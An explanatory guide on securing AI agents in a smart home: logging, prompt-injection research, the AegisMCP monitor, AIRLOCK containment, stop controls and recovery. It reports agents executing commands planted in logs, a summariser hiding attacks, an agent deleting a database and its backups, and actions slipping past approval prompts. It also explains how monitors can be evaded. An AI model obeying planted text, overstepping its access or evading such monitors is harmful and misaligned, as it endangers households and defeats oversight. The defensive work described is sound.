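Their system publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They consider this worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and haven't agreed on anyone to trust. For a home, storing the hashes on Anna's phone is enough.

A chain can be valid even when its entries are false. Dai and colleagues added a chain to an agent program's log and made the program write false entries, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. If an attacker controls the gate, its new entries can't be trusted either, but the older ones remain reliable up to the last hash that reached the phone.

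### Keeping stored attack text away from agents

A log of injection attempts can contain the injected text. If a resident asks the planner what the gate blocked this week and the planner reads the log, that text could still manipulate the planner. It may look more credible there because it comes from the household's own security record.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix faults, using 32 planted instructions with five trials of each. The models ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When told to report and change nothing, most never ran the command, but Llama still did in 30% of trials. Microsoft's injection filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same instructions outside a log. The assistants could run arbitrary commands,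 which a home agent shouldn't be able to do, and newer models probably resist better.

Text planted in logs can make a model's summary untrustworthy even when the model has no tools. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave security logs to GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, without giving it any tools. When it summarised the logs, one type of planted text made it omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. Restricting the model to fixed forms of answer reduced this to 38%. A household that relied on such a summary could believe it was safe during an attack.

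OpenClaw, the personal agent from the worm experiments, had a flaw of this kind. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how a stranger who could connect to the program could get nearly 15,000 characters into its logs. The agent reads these logs when its owner asks for help with a fault. In the test, the agent noticed the planted text and warned about it. The developers have since fixed the flaw, and GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.13 as affected. The developers' notice, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, describes the impact as limited if nobody feeds the logs to a model.

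The example household can follow that advice by keeping suspect text in an encrypted store that no agent may open. The log holds only a hash of the text, so the gate can detect the same text if it comes back, but not if even one comma has changed. The gate should compute the hash with a secret key, or anyone who obtained the log could guess short texts and check each guess against the hash. Free text in a call's arguments, such as the body of an email, should also go in the store.

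Ordinary code can produce the weekly summary by counting fixed fields, with entries such as "three blocked window commands, all after reading calendar events". If a resident wants to read the original text, the log viewer should show it as plain text with links disabled.

### AegisMCP's automatic monitoring

Few households will read a log every week. *AegisMCP* describes a detector that monitors the record and raises an alarm when a pattern looks like an attack. Its collector captures three types of event:

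- an agent calls a tool;
- an agent installs or registers a new MCP server;
- a tool connects to an outside address, with the destination, port and number of bytes.

The collector doesn't store the contents of messages, so the detector looks for suspicious combinations of ordinary steps. For example, an agent might read a configuration file, summarise it, write a log entry and send the summary to an unfamiliar website.

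Every ten seconds, the software turns the latest events into a graph. Its points include agents, MCP servers, tools, devices, files, sessions and outside addresses. Each line between points is an event, such as an agent calling a tool or a tool operating a device. A small neural network scores each new line. The detector combines this score with the length and branching of the session's chain of calls, how recently something was installed, whether this type of connection is new, and details such as the destination. Depending on the total, it raises no alert, a low-level alert or a high-level alert.

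The test bench had one real device, a camera with a siren, and 19 simulated ones, including two door locks, a thermostat and a leak sensor. The detector ran on the same mini-PC as Home Assistant. The researchers generated 24 to 48 hours of simulated daily activity, in which about 10% of the sessions were attacks. They compared several detectors on sessions held back from training.

| Detector | AUROC | Attack sessions caught at the 2% setting | False alarms per hour |
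|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 55.7% | 0.072 |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 12.7% | 0.000 |
| Order of tool calls | 0.944 | 22.8% | 0.036 |
| Graph network with separate relation types | 0.828 | 32.9% | 0.000 |
| Basic graph network | 0.735 | 0.0% | 0.000 |

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack session above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is a poor guide for a household. AegisMCP and the traffic-only detector have AUROCs within 0.01 of each other, but at the setting that limits false alarms, AegisMCP catches 56% of attacks and the traffic-only detector catches less than a quarter as many.

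The real detection rate could be lower. Simple rules, with some manual checks, labelled the test sessions, and one rule checked whether an agent installed a new tool provider and then called it. The detector uses the same pattern as a warning sign, so part of its score may reflect agreement with the rules. The two kinds of attack in the scored data were data theft through chains of tools and the installation of a malicious server. The bench also ran scenarios in which a door was unlocked at night, a camera was switched on silently or an alarm was suppressed, but *AegisMCP* gives no separate detection rates for these.

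The alarm would also come too late to keep a door locked. The software collects events for ten seconds, waits two more for late ones, and then scores them in less than a millisecond. A lock can turn within a second or two of the command, so the detector can supplement the gate but can't replace it. It also can't detect actions that bypass MCP, and an attacker who spreads the steps over several hours is harder to catch.

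### From alarms per hour to alarms worth reading

At 0.072 false alarms an hour, a household would get about 1.7 a day, or roughly 630 a year. This rate doesn't obviously fit with the 2% setting. If 2% of harmless sessions set off an alarm, 0.072 alarms an hour would mean only 3.6 harmless sessions an hour, but *AegisMCP* describes tens of thousands of sessions in 24 to 48 hours. At the 2% setting, even 10,000 sessions in 48 hours, nine tenths of them harmless, would produce 3.75 false alarms an hour, or 90 a day.

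The likely explanation is that 2% was a ceiling. The researchers chose a threshold that kept false positives at or below 2% on one set of data, then applied it to another set, where the rate could be lower. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that rate. False-alarm rates of 0.072 and 0.036 an hour match two alarms and one alarm in about 28 hours. The detection rates match whole numbers out of 79 attack sessions; for example, 44 of 79 is 55.7%. If those 79 were a tenth of all test sessions, about 711 sessions were harmless, and two false alarms among them would be a rate of 0.28%.

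This reconstruction could be wrong, and even if it is right, two false alarms are too few to establish a rate. At 95% confidence, two in 28 hours could mean a true rate anywhere from one every five days to six a day. The researchers also divided their data by session, so the test set may contain only part of each hour's activity. If so, a detector that monitored all of the activity would raise more alarms.

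The share of alarms that are real, called precision, also depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of sessions that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With r at 55.7%, the formula gives:

| Attacks among sessions | Real alarms if f is 2% | Real alarms if f is 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
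| 1 in 10, as in the test | 76% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row fits an ordinary home, but it is surely not the top one. If a household runs 100 agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack, it will face an attack about every three months. At the 2% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise around 200 false alarms between attacks and miss nearly half of the attacks.

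The household can put most alarms on a weekly list and interrupt someone only when an alarm involves a new tool provider or a protected device. *AegisMCP* also suggests adding harmless patterns that keep recurring to an allowed list. That should reduce alarms, but each entry should name the exact tool and destination, because an attack could match a broader entry and raise no alarm.

### What the log reveals about the household

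A single log entry about a lamp is harmless, but a month of them shows when people get up, when they go to bed and which evenings the house is empty. Voice requests show who was talking to the assistant and when. A burglar or a controlling partner could use this. AegisMCP leaves out the contents of messages, which hides what people said, but the remaining entries still show when they were at home.

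The log should therefore stay in the house, encrypted, on the gate's computer or another one that no agent can read. Storing the log locally doesn't keep it private if a hosted model processes it. HearthNet keeps its repository at home but uses models from outside providers, so the messages its observer agent processes leave the house.

*AuthGuard-R* recommends keeping only the evidence an investigation needs, but deleting entries from a hash chain normally breaks it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries and keeping their hashes and decisions. In a home, this keeps too much, because the remaining times and decisions reveal the household's routine. A better method is to delete the oldest entries completely and keep the last deleted hash as the starting value for the rest. Git is poorly suited to this because deleting a file from the current version leaves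 it in the history.

The example household might choose these periods:

| Record | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and heating | 7 days | Adult residents, without names |
| Mail, calendar and shopping calls | 30 days | The account's owner |
| Window calls, and blocked camera or lock calls | 90 days | Adult residents, without names |
| Suspect text | 30 days, or until the vendor closes the report | The owner of the account that received it |

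These retention periods are judgements, and a household with no history of attacks could shorten them. Blocked calls stay in the log longest because an instruction planted in an agent's memory may not take effect for weeks, and a resident would then need older entries to find its source.

The person who installed the system can usually read everything on its disk. Encrypting each adult's mail and calendar entries with that adult's own key limits this, as long as the installer doesn't also hold the keys. The system could also notify people when someone else opens their entries. That would discourage snooping, but it could expose a victim of abuse who is gathering evidence, so each adult should be able to export their own entries without alerting anyone. Guests and children can appear as "guest" and "child", since the gate needs only their permissions.

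### Reporting an attempt to a vendor

To reproduce the fault, a vendor needs to know the product and its version, the type of content that carried the instruction, the call the agent proposed, the gate's decision and what the device did. The household can export the relevant entries and remove names and unrelated events. It should send the suspect text as a clearly labelled attachment, because the vendor may use an AI model to sort incoming reports.

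Higginbotham (2026), in *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics*, reports that 84% of 80 manufacturers give security researchers an easy-to-find contact. About 13 don't, and households may be able to reach those only through ordinary customer support.

The report should begin with what the agent did, such as "A calendar invitation made the assistant try to open my window", rather than "your filter missed this text". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* says that an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, for example, qualifies for a reward. But when Shah told Google that its filter had missed planted text in logs, the company replied that bypassing its safety filters was out of scope, however serious the bypass.

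## Stopping the spread after an alert and restoring the home

By the time a monitor raises an alarm, other agents may already be using the bad data. Suppose a calendar entry wrongly shows the family as away until Sunday. The mail-and-calendar agent passes this to the planner, which asks the device agent to turn the heating down and prepares to have the shopping agent order groceries for Sunday instead of tomorrow. Shutting off only the mail-and-calendar agent would not help, because two other agents already have the false date. Shutting off all four would stop the spread, but the lights would stop responding and the family couldn't get answers about the school run.

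Zhan and colleagues measured this problem in a small smart-home service. An assistant handles a request every two seconds on average, and 30% of the requests operate a desk lamp. A planner gives the assistant a device schedule once, at the start, which stays in the assistant's memory. A separate automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one schedule entry and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of the service's 81 tasks had used the bad schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had run. Another 13 wrong lamp commands were still to come, the first about eight seconds later.

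Emptying the queue of waiting commands at the alert would not have helped much. Across the researchers' tests, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions by then. The other 75 came from work that had not yet started.

### Tracing who read what

In November 2026, Zhan and colleagues published AIRLOCK, which they built for this situation. EdgeCitadel's delegation tree limits what agents may do but can't stop a false date from passing between them. AIRLOCK therefore keeps a provenance graph, a record of which agent read which output and when. Software on each computer writes the entries, so the graph doesn't depend on agents reporting honestly.

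An alert names a faulty output or a misbehaving agent. From there, the controller follows the graph forward with this rule:

taint(v) ⟺ v ∈ X₀, or there is a link u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

X₀ is whatever the alert identified, and u → v means that v used something from u. Under the time condition, an agent isn't tainted by what it read from a source before that source became tainted. For example, if the planner read the false entry at three o'clock, a request that the device agent took from it at two doesn't taint the device agent, but a request at five past three does. Taint also carries over from one turn of a conversation to the next, since the agent remembers the earlier turn.

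The rule errs on the side of marking too much, because it assumes an agent used everything it received unless the agent declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three pieces of outdated text led AIRLOCK to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board.

An alert may also report only a symptom, such as a cold house. AIRLOCK then follows the graph backward to find possible causes. In simulation, the true cause was among its top three candidates in 97% of cases but ranked first in only 37%, so a resident should consider all three.

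### Full quarantine and the cheapest cut

AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine, which pauses every tainted agent, blocks its outgoing actions and holds every tainted output. It needs no further calculation, but it also stops any harmless work those agents were doing.

The alternative, which Zhan and colleagues call the optimized cut, closes only the routes from tainted agents to protected actions. The controller draws a second graph that contains only current work: running agents, unread messages, pending actions and the next steps each agent's permissions allow. It can close certain routes with each of its switches, such as pausing an agent, holding a message or withdrawing one permission. It estimates how much healthy work each switch would stop, then looks for the set of switches that closes every route while stopping the least healthy work. This is a version of the minimum-cut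 problem from graph theory.

A switch counts only if it will work in time. The condition is

t_now + β + L < d

where β is a small planning allowance, L is the time a computer needs to apply the switch, and d is the earliest moment at which the unwanted action could run. The researchers set β to 0.05 seconds and L to 0.4 seconds in most tests.

The calculation for the false "away" entry is small enough to do by hand. When the alert comes, the mail-and-calendar agent has finished its task. The planner and the device agent have read the entry, but the shopping agent hasn't. The household wants to protect the boiler, the window and grocery orders. Three routes are open: the device agent can send a boiler command or a window command, and the planner can ask the shopping agent for an order. The costs are invented for illustration.

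| Switch | Route it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the planner | Orders | 10 |
| Pause the shopping agent | Orders | 4 |
| Hold the planner's messages to the shopping agent | Orders | 1 |
| Pause the device agent | Boiler and window | 6 |
| Block the device agent's boiler commands | Boiler | 2 |
| Block the device agent's window commands | Window | 1 |

Holding the planner's messages is the lowest-weight way to stop an order, at 1. Blocking the boiler and window commands separately has a weight of 3, half that of pausing the device agent. Together, these two steps form the minimum cut, with a total weight of 4, and the lights keep working. Full quarantine would pause both the planner and the device agent, with a total weight of 16.

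Now suppose the device agent is due to send its boiler command in 0.3 seconds. The gate's computer needs 0.4 seconds to block boiler commands, or 0.45 with the allowance, which is too late. Another computer can pause the device agent in 0.15 seconds, including the allowance, so the controller has to choose that instead. The pause also closes the window route, and the value of the minimum cut rises from 4 to 7.

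The weakest part of the method is its estimate of how much work will be lost. In the main tests, the rankings of estimated and actual losses had a correlation of only 0.13. In a later check, a different estimate, based on the work an agent was still expected to do, raised the correlation to 0.7. A bad estimate wastes healthy work, but it doesn't let a protected action through, because the controller only accepts sets of switches that close every route.

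### Fence, then prune

The controller has incomplete information when the alert comes, because agents keep working while it calculates and log entries from different computers arrive late and out of order. Commands to apply a switch can also be late. At the busiest computer in the tests, the slowest 1% took at least 2.3 seconds, compared with the planned 0.4 seconds. AIRLOCK therefore blocks more than it needs to at first and releases the excess later.

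1. Fence. The controller applies its first cut and marks every agent that the bad data could still reach, so that new messages from those agents wait. If a deadline is close or a switch may be late, it also blocks every exit from the tainted agents that it can.
2. Wait for confirmation. Each computer confirms that its switches are on and how far its log had got at that moment. The controller reads every log up to that point, updates the taint and checks that no route is still open.
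3. Prune. The controller works out the cheapest cut again with the complete information. It lifts an extra hold only if the remaining switches still close every route.

In the household example, the controller might first pause the device agent to stop the boiler command. Once the gate confirms that it is blocking boiler and window commands, the controller can release the agent, and the lights respond again.

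Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can run after the second step is complete, assuming that the alert identified the true source and that every action passes through software that AIRLOCK controls. Half of the main test runs completed that step within 0.18 seconds. AIRLOCK doesn't reverse actions that ran before then. If a computer never confirms, the holds stay in place, which is safe for a window but could leave a house without agent-controlled heating.

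### The lamp service under seven responses

The researchers ran the lamp service five times with each response and each alert time. An early alert came before the assistant read the schedule, and a late one came 15 seconds after it started work. Each cell gives the average per run after an early alert, then after a late one.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on bad data | Correct answers | Automation commands |
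|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 17 / 11 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| AIRLOCK, optimized cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

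Blocking the schedule was the best response when the alert came early. After a late alert, blocking it stopped none of the 13 bad commands because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. G-Safeguard, which cuts the planner's future links, did little at either time because the planner sends the schedule only once.

Stopping the planner's whole team protected the lamp by shutting down the assistant. Blocking all device commands also protected the lamp, but it blocked every command from the automation agent, which had never read the schedule. Both AIRLOCK methods stopped the bad lamp commands without affecting the automation agent.

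The optimized cut let the assistant keep talking, but after a late alert, every answer it gave was derived from the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues had classed spoken replies as unprotected, so the cut did not have to block them. A household might prefer the assistant to stay silent, because an assistant that wrongly treats the family as away can mislead someone about when a carer is coming, and no gate checks what that person does next.

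After an early alert, both AIRLOCK methods also did worse than blocking the schedule. They placed their hold before the assistant's first read in only one of five runs, so correct answers averaged 9 out of 45. In simulation, the cut blocked the read in all 120 runs once the researchers assigned no value to answers based on bad data. A household that notices a false calendar entry before any agent has read it should delete the entry and leave the agents alone.

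### Runs with language models

The lamp service used scripted agents, but Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials with real language models, which prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. Room agents set physical lamps and posted announcements, which both counted as protected actions. A scripted agent ran the lobby lamps without reading the calendar, and an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. In runs with a fault, the researchers corrupted one booking as either the planner or a single room agent read it, and raised the alert 20 seconds later.

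The tests covered six set-ups: two self-hosted models (Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B), three cloud models (GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5), and an Opus planner with Qwen agents. The model that read the corrupted booking adopted it in every faulted run, including all 80 with Qwen, so a stronger model would not have protected the rooms. This result isn't surprising, because the booking contained a false fact but no suspicious instruction.

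Without containment, the Qwen agents carried out 60 wrong protected actions after the alert, and Gemma and the cloud models carried out 75 in 20 runs. With either AIRLOCK method, none of the models carried out a wrong protected action after the alert. AIRLOCK's gateway held 704 lamp commands, and none changed a lamp.

When the planner had read the bad booking, full quarantine stopped the assistant, so all six questions went unanswered. The optimized cut kept it running, and it answered every question correctly except the one about the corrupted room. This result isn't directly comparable with the lamp service's much worse one, which counted any answer derived from the bad schedule as wrong. For the assistant, the researchers checked whether each answer was true, and most of the calendar was accurate.

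The damage was even smaller when only one room agent had read the bad booking. The other rooms completed all 20 of their scheduled lamp commands, and the lobby kept its automation.

### Stop controls in A2A and LangGraph

Most agent software offers simpler controls. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents from different makers hand each other tasks. LangGraph is a framework that runs agents as a graph of connected steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. Zhan and colleagues ran the same office-style workflows and faults through both. A run counted as clean if no tainted protected action followed the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work that survived without a rerun.

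| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block, then resume | 6 of 18 | – |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
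| AIRLOCK: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

A2A's controls fail for the same reason the lamp service did. Cancelling an agent's tasks doesn't affect the agents that have read its output, and A2A keeps no record of which agents those are. The researchers reviewed seven products and found that none of their built-in controls acts on agents that have read a faulty output.

LangGraph's "time travel" feature instead returns the run to a checkpoint before the fault and repeats everything after it. In the tests, this repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. LangChain's *Time travel*, part of the developer's documentation, warns that replaying a checkpoint doesn't reverse earlier effects such as sent messages. Repeating a thermostat setting does no harm, but repeating a supermarket order leads to a second delivery.

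The gap between AIRLOCK's two methods matters less than it appears to in the table. In the runs the researchers could match, the cut kept 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine, which could be chance. It did clearly better only when tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions, keeping 100% of work while full quarantine kept 54%. A home with four agents would probably do well enough with full quarantine, which used half as many control messages and needs no cost estimates.

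### What has to go right first

Containment begins with an alert. In most of these tests the researchers supplied the alert, which was always true and named the right source. EdgeCitadel's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults were agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. A false booking involves neither, so a household would need another detector to catch it, and even AegisMCP missed nearly half of the attacks in its test.

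The tests also excluded attackers who adapt to the system. Such an attacker could wait until the alert has passed, or try to trigger false alerts so that the defence turns off the household's agents. Any automatic quarantine should therefore not apply to the boiler's thermostat or the smoke alarms.

The prototype also had trouble with large numbers of agents, although a home is unlikely to have that many. With 63 agents, log entries reached the central controller 27 to 91 seconds late. None of the 22 runs reached the confirmed stage, and only one was clean after the alert, but the controller never reported the fault as contained when it wasn't. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's comfortable limit at roughly ten agents on three computers.

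### When "stop" doesn't stop

Stopping even a single agent is harder than it looks. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancel and timeout controls of six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Every framework had at least one control that didn't fully do what its name implies.

| Control | What a user would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing runs until the user answers | In all five frameworks that ask beforehand, another action in the same step ran during the wait |
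| Cancel | Nothing runs afterwards | In all six, a tool that had already started could still finish its action |
| Timeout | Nothing runs after the deadline | In four of six, the action still took effect |
| Resume after approval | Finished work stays finished | In two of the five tested, an earlier action ran twice |

The sixth framework, CrewAI, prompts the user only after a tool has run. The approval failure is the most serious because it means a refusal has no effect. Suppose the planner starts a grocery order and requests approval of its plan in the same step. The order goes through while Anna is still reading the prompt, so the groceries arrive even though she then presses "no".

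Khan tested whether real models trigger this by running four of them through an unmodified LangGraph on three tasks. The action ran during the wait for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. Whenever a model put the action and the approval request in the same step, the action ran. Khan chose the three tasks because they provoke the failure, so the overall rate of 18% doesn't measure how often it happens in everyday use. In an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, models mostly made such changes one at a time.

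Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a gate outside the agent framework, like the one in the example household. It let none of the actions through in the same 1,200 runs. In the customer-service benchmark, it refused no legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. The household's gate can copy its four rules:

- Hold an action until someone has decided on it.
- Refuse a rejected action if the agent submits it again.
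- Give each action an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, and release each identifier once.
- After a resident cancels a session, refuse every later call from it.

The last rule makes a stop button work without the agent's cooperation. Under MCP, a tool provider may ignore a request to cancel and keep working, so the gate has to refuse the result. These rules apply only to actions that pass through the gate.

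A proper stop must also halt any helper agents and withdraw every open approval request, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software around an agent's model. Otherwise, Anna could find yesterday's window prompt on her phone and approve a command from an agent that someone has already shut down.

### Memory that stays corrupted

In the lamp service, none of the responses to a late alert produced any correct answers. AIRLOCK stops an agent's actions in the outside world but doesn't repair its memory. A false entry in long-term memory remains after the conversation ends, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that agents retrieve such entries without checking where they came from.

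Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared ways to repair an agent's memory after a failure. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with at least one poisoned, outdated or misplaced memory that had led to a wrong answer. Every method received a list of the faulty memories. The "Failed again" column gives the share of corrected cases in which the agent still got the same request wrong with the repaired memory.

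| Repair | Answer corrected | Failed again | Harmless memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Trace the fault and redo the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Trace the fault and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

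The researchers developed the tracing method themselves. It follows the faulty memory through the agent's claims, plans and actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes only the steps that led to the answer. This method corrected the most answers, but more than a quarter of its repairs didn't last. Repairs made by redoing nearly everything lasted better but took four times as many model calls.

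Deleting all memories scored poorly partly because the test's correct answers depended on the user's own preferences, and any answer that left one out counted as a failure. A household can re-enter its preferences from the settings that only residents can edit. It also won't have the list of faulty memories that every method received in the test, or the detailed records that tracing needs. Full deletion works without either, so it suits a home better than the table suggests.

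*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a way to find poisoned memories from inside the agent. The method gently probes the agent's memory and suppresses the abnormal entries that surface. A resident would have no simple way to check that it had found every poisoned memory.

Deletion has to remove an entry completely. Many memory systems instead keep an old fact and mark it as no longer valid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five of them a withdrawn rule and its replacement. Two systems returned both rules, ranked the withdrawn one first every time and led the agent to the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and shared copies can also bring back a deleted entry after an apparent clean-up.

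### What a household can put back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state has to exist, the person restoring it has to be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The damage in a home varies a great deal by these conditions:

| Damage | What the household can do |
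|---|---|
| Heating turned down | Set it back |
| Calendar event deleted | Restore it from a copy, unless a guest has already acted on the cancellation |
| Groceries ordered | Cancel or return them, perhaps at a cost |
| Window opened | Close it, and check whether anyone came in |
| Holiday dates emailed | Warn the people affected or change the plans |

Restoring too much causes new damage. In file experiments, restoring the whole earlier version erased changes that someone else had made since. If an event is missing from the calendar, the household should restore only that event, because restoring all of yesterday's calendar would erase the appointment Anna added this morning.

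To find the damage, a resident needs a log that links each action to the data behind it, as the gate's "content read" field does. A resident who discovers one false entry can then list everything that followed from it. Few systems are built for this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works.

No login that an agent can use should be able to delete or overwrite the household's backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database and then its backups, using one login that covered both.

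### A recovery procedure without special software

A household without any of these research systems can still stop a spread by hand. Someone should first deal with anything in the home that is already dangerous, such as an open window next to a child.

1. Cut the agents' access to devices. If the home has a gate, switch it to refuse every call. If not, disconnect the computer that runs the agents, or pause the assistant's link to the hub from the hub's own app. Leave the hub itself running, because the heating and sensors may depend on it, and leave the log running too. Do this before trying to work out what happened, since in the lamp service the next bad command was only seconds away.

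2. Revoke the tokens. Use a phone or computer that no agent controls, sign out every active session for the mail, shop and device accounts, and then issue new passwords. Changing a password may leave old sessions open. Revoking a token also leaves behind anything a service has already accepted, as well as triggers and delegated tasks that came from it, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). Look through the hub and the makers' apps for unfamiliar schedules, and through the mail account for new forwarding rules. Cancel open orders with the shop directly.

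3. Put each device in a safe state by hand. Close the window, check the lock, close the camera's shutter and set the boiler to its own thermostat. Look at the devices themselves, because the app may be showing a false status. Anyone in the house should be able to do this without an account. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no login and the oven has no mechanical off switch.

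4. Save the evidence and find the source. Copy the log to a device the agents can't reach. Search it for whatever the misled agent read before its first wrong action, then for every other agent that read the same thing or received output based on it. Delete the planted event or message from the account after saving a copy.

5. Clear the agents' memory. Delete conversations, saved memories, summaries and any notes the agents share, and replace their startup files with clean copies. Re-enter important facts, such as a nut allergy, from the household's own settings. Then ask each agent a question that the false entry would have affected. A right answer doesn't prove that the memory is clean, but a wrong one shows that it isn't.

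6. Let the agents back one at a time. Give each one a new token and start with permission to read only. Begin with the device agent, limited to sensors and then lights, and follow it with the shopping agent and the planner. Leave the mail-and-calendar agent until last, because the mailbox may contain a second copy of the planted text. A few days between agents gives a delayed instruction some time to show itself, and if a problem returns, the most recent addition is the first suspect. Restore the window permission only after all four have run together without trouble.

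The order of steps 2 and 6 matters because restarting agents with the old logins and the old mailbox could let the same fault recur. OpenAI saw this happen when newly started agents rebuilt the message board it had wiped.

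## Testing an installation and judging a consumer product

After letting its agents back one at a time, a household can test whether its gate would stop another planted invitation by sending itself one. The same test is worth running on a new installation and after every update, since an update can change the model, the tools or the permissions.

### A safe set-up

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested their agents on a mix of dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light, and connected nothing critical. The example household can do the same with two spare lamps. It disconnects the real window and front-door lock from the hub for the afternoon, then registers one lamp in the gate as a window and the other as a front-door lock. The gate's rules for those devices then apply to the lamps, and a lamp comes on if a planted instruction gets through.

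Each test needs an expected result, written down beforehand. *PromptShield Home* set the right decision for each scene before recording it, and paired some scenes that differ in one detail, such as an empty room and an occupied one. A household can pair each planted invitation with an ordinary one from the same sender. A gate that blocks every action related to both invitations has failed the ordinary half of the test.

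| Test | What the household does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Puts a harmless request to open the test window in each input source | The lamp stays off, and the log names the source |
| Ordinary tasks | Makes 20 everyday requests, with and without planted text present | Both rounds give the same results |
| Misbehaving agent | Replaces an agent with a script that tries every tool | The gate blocks every call outside the rules |
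| Cut network | Disconnects the internet, then the gate, while a call waits for approval | Switches and the boiler's thermostat work, and the waiting call expires |
| Emergency | Presses the smoke detector's test button while the agents are paused | The alarm sounds at once |

The household's list has six input sources to test. The household can send the email and the invitation from a friend's account, play a recording through the television, hold a printed card in front of the camera, and add a dummy device to the hub that returns a false error message. It can't edit the supermarket's product pages, so it needs a small web page of its own to test shop text. If the assistant reads phone notifications, those need testing too.

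The wording should vary, but it doesn't have to be clever. Some instructions should ask for the action immediately, and others should ask for it only after someone says a word such as "thanks". A few should contain only a false claim, such as a wrong indoor temperature. Afterwards, someone has to delete all the test text, including anything the agents saved to memory.

The script for the misbehaving agent contains no model, so it makes the same attempts each time. It should run once under each agent's identity and try to unlock the test door, set the heating to 22 degrees, write a schedule, reuse yesterday's approval and contact an agent it has no reason to contact. Zhan and colleagues also had rogue agents take undeclared actions that their permissions allowed. In the example household, a script could switch the lights 60 times an hour without breaking a rule, which may persuade the residents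 to lower that limit.

A slow network can be worse than one that has failed completely. When Zhan and colleagues delayed control messages by four seconds, AIRLOCK's median time to confirmed containment rose from 0.12 to 6.17 seconds, but it still let no wrong action through after the alert. A version that ignored deadlines let a wrong action through in one of 12 runs because it relied on a block that arrived too late.

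For the emergency test, the household should first warn any company that monitors its alarm. It should repeat the test with the internet disconnected, and check that the front door opens from inside. Low test scores are one reason to keep agents out of the emergency path. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez had Claude Opus 4.7 generate their failure scenarios, which include threats to life, and checked each one by hand. On 25 of them, the best of 24 combinations of model and method scored 48.6%, give or take 10 points. The score, F1, is lower when an agent misses necessary commands or issues unnecessary ones.

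### Four measures to report together

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness when reported alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Planted instructions that changed a device, divided by all planted instructions | A system that does nothing scores 0% |
| Completed tasks | Ordinary requests carried out correctly, divided by all ordinary requests | An unprotected system can score 100% |
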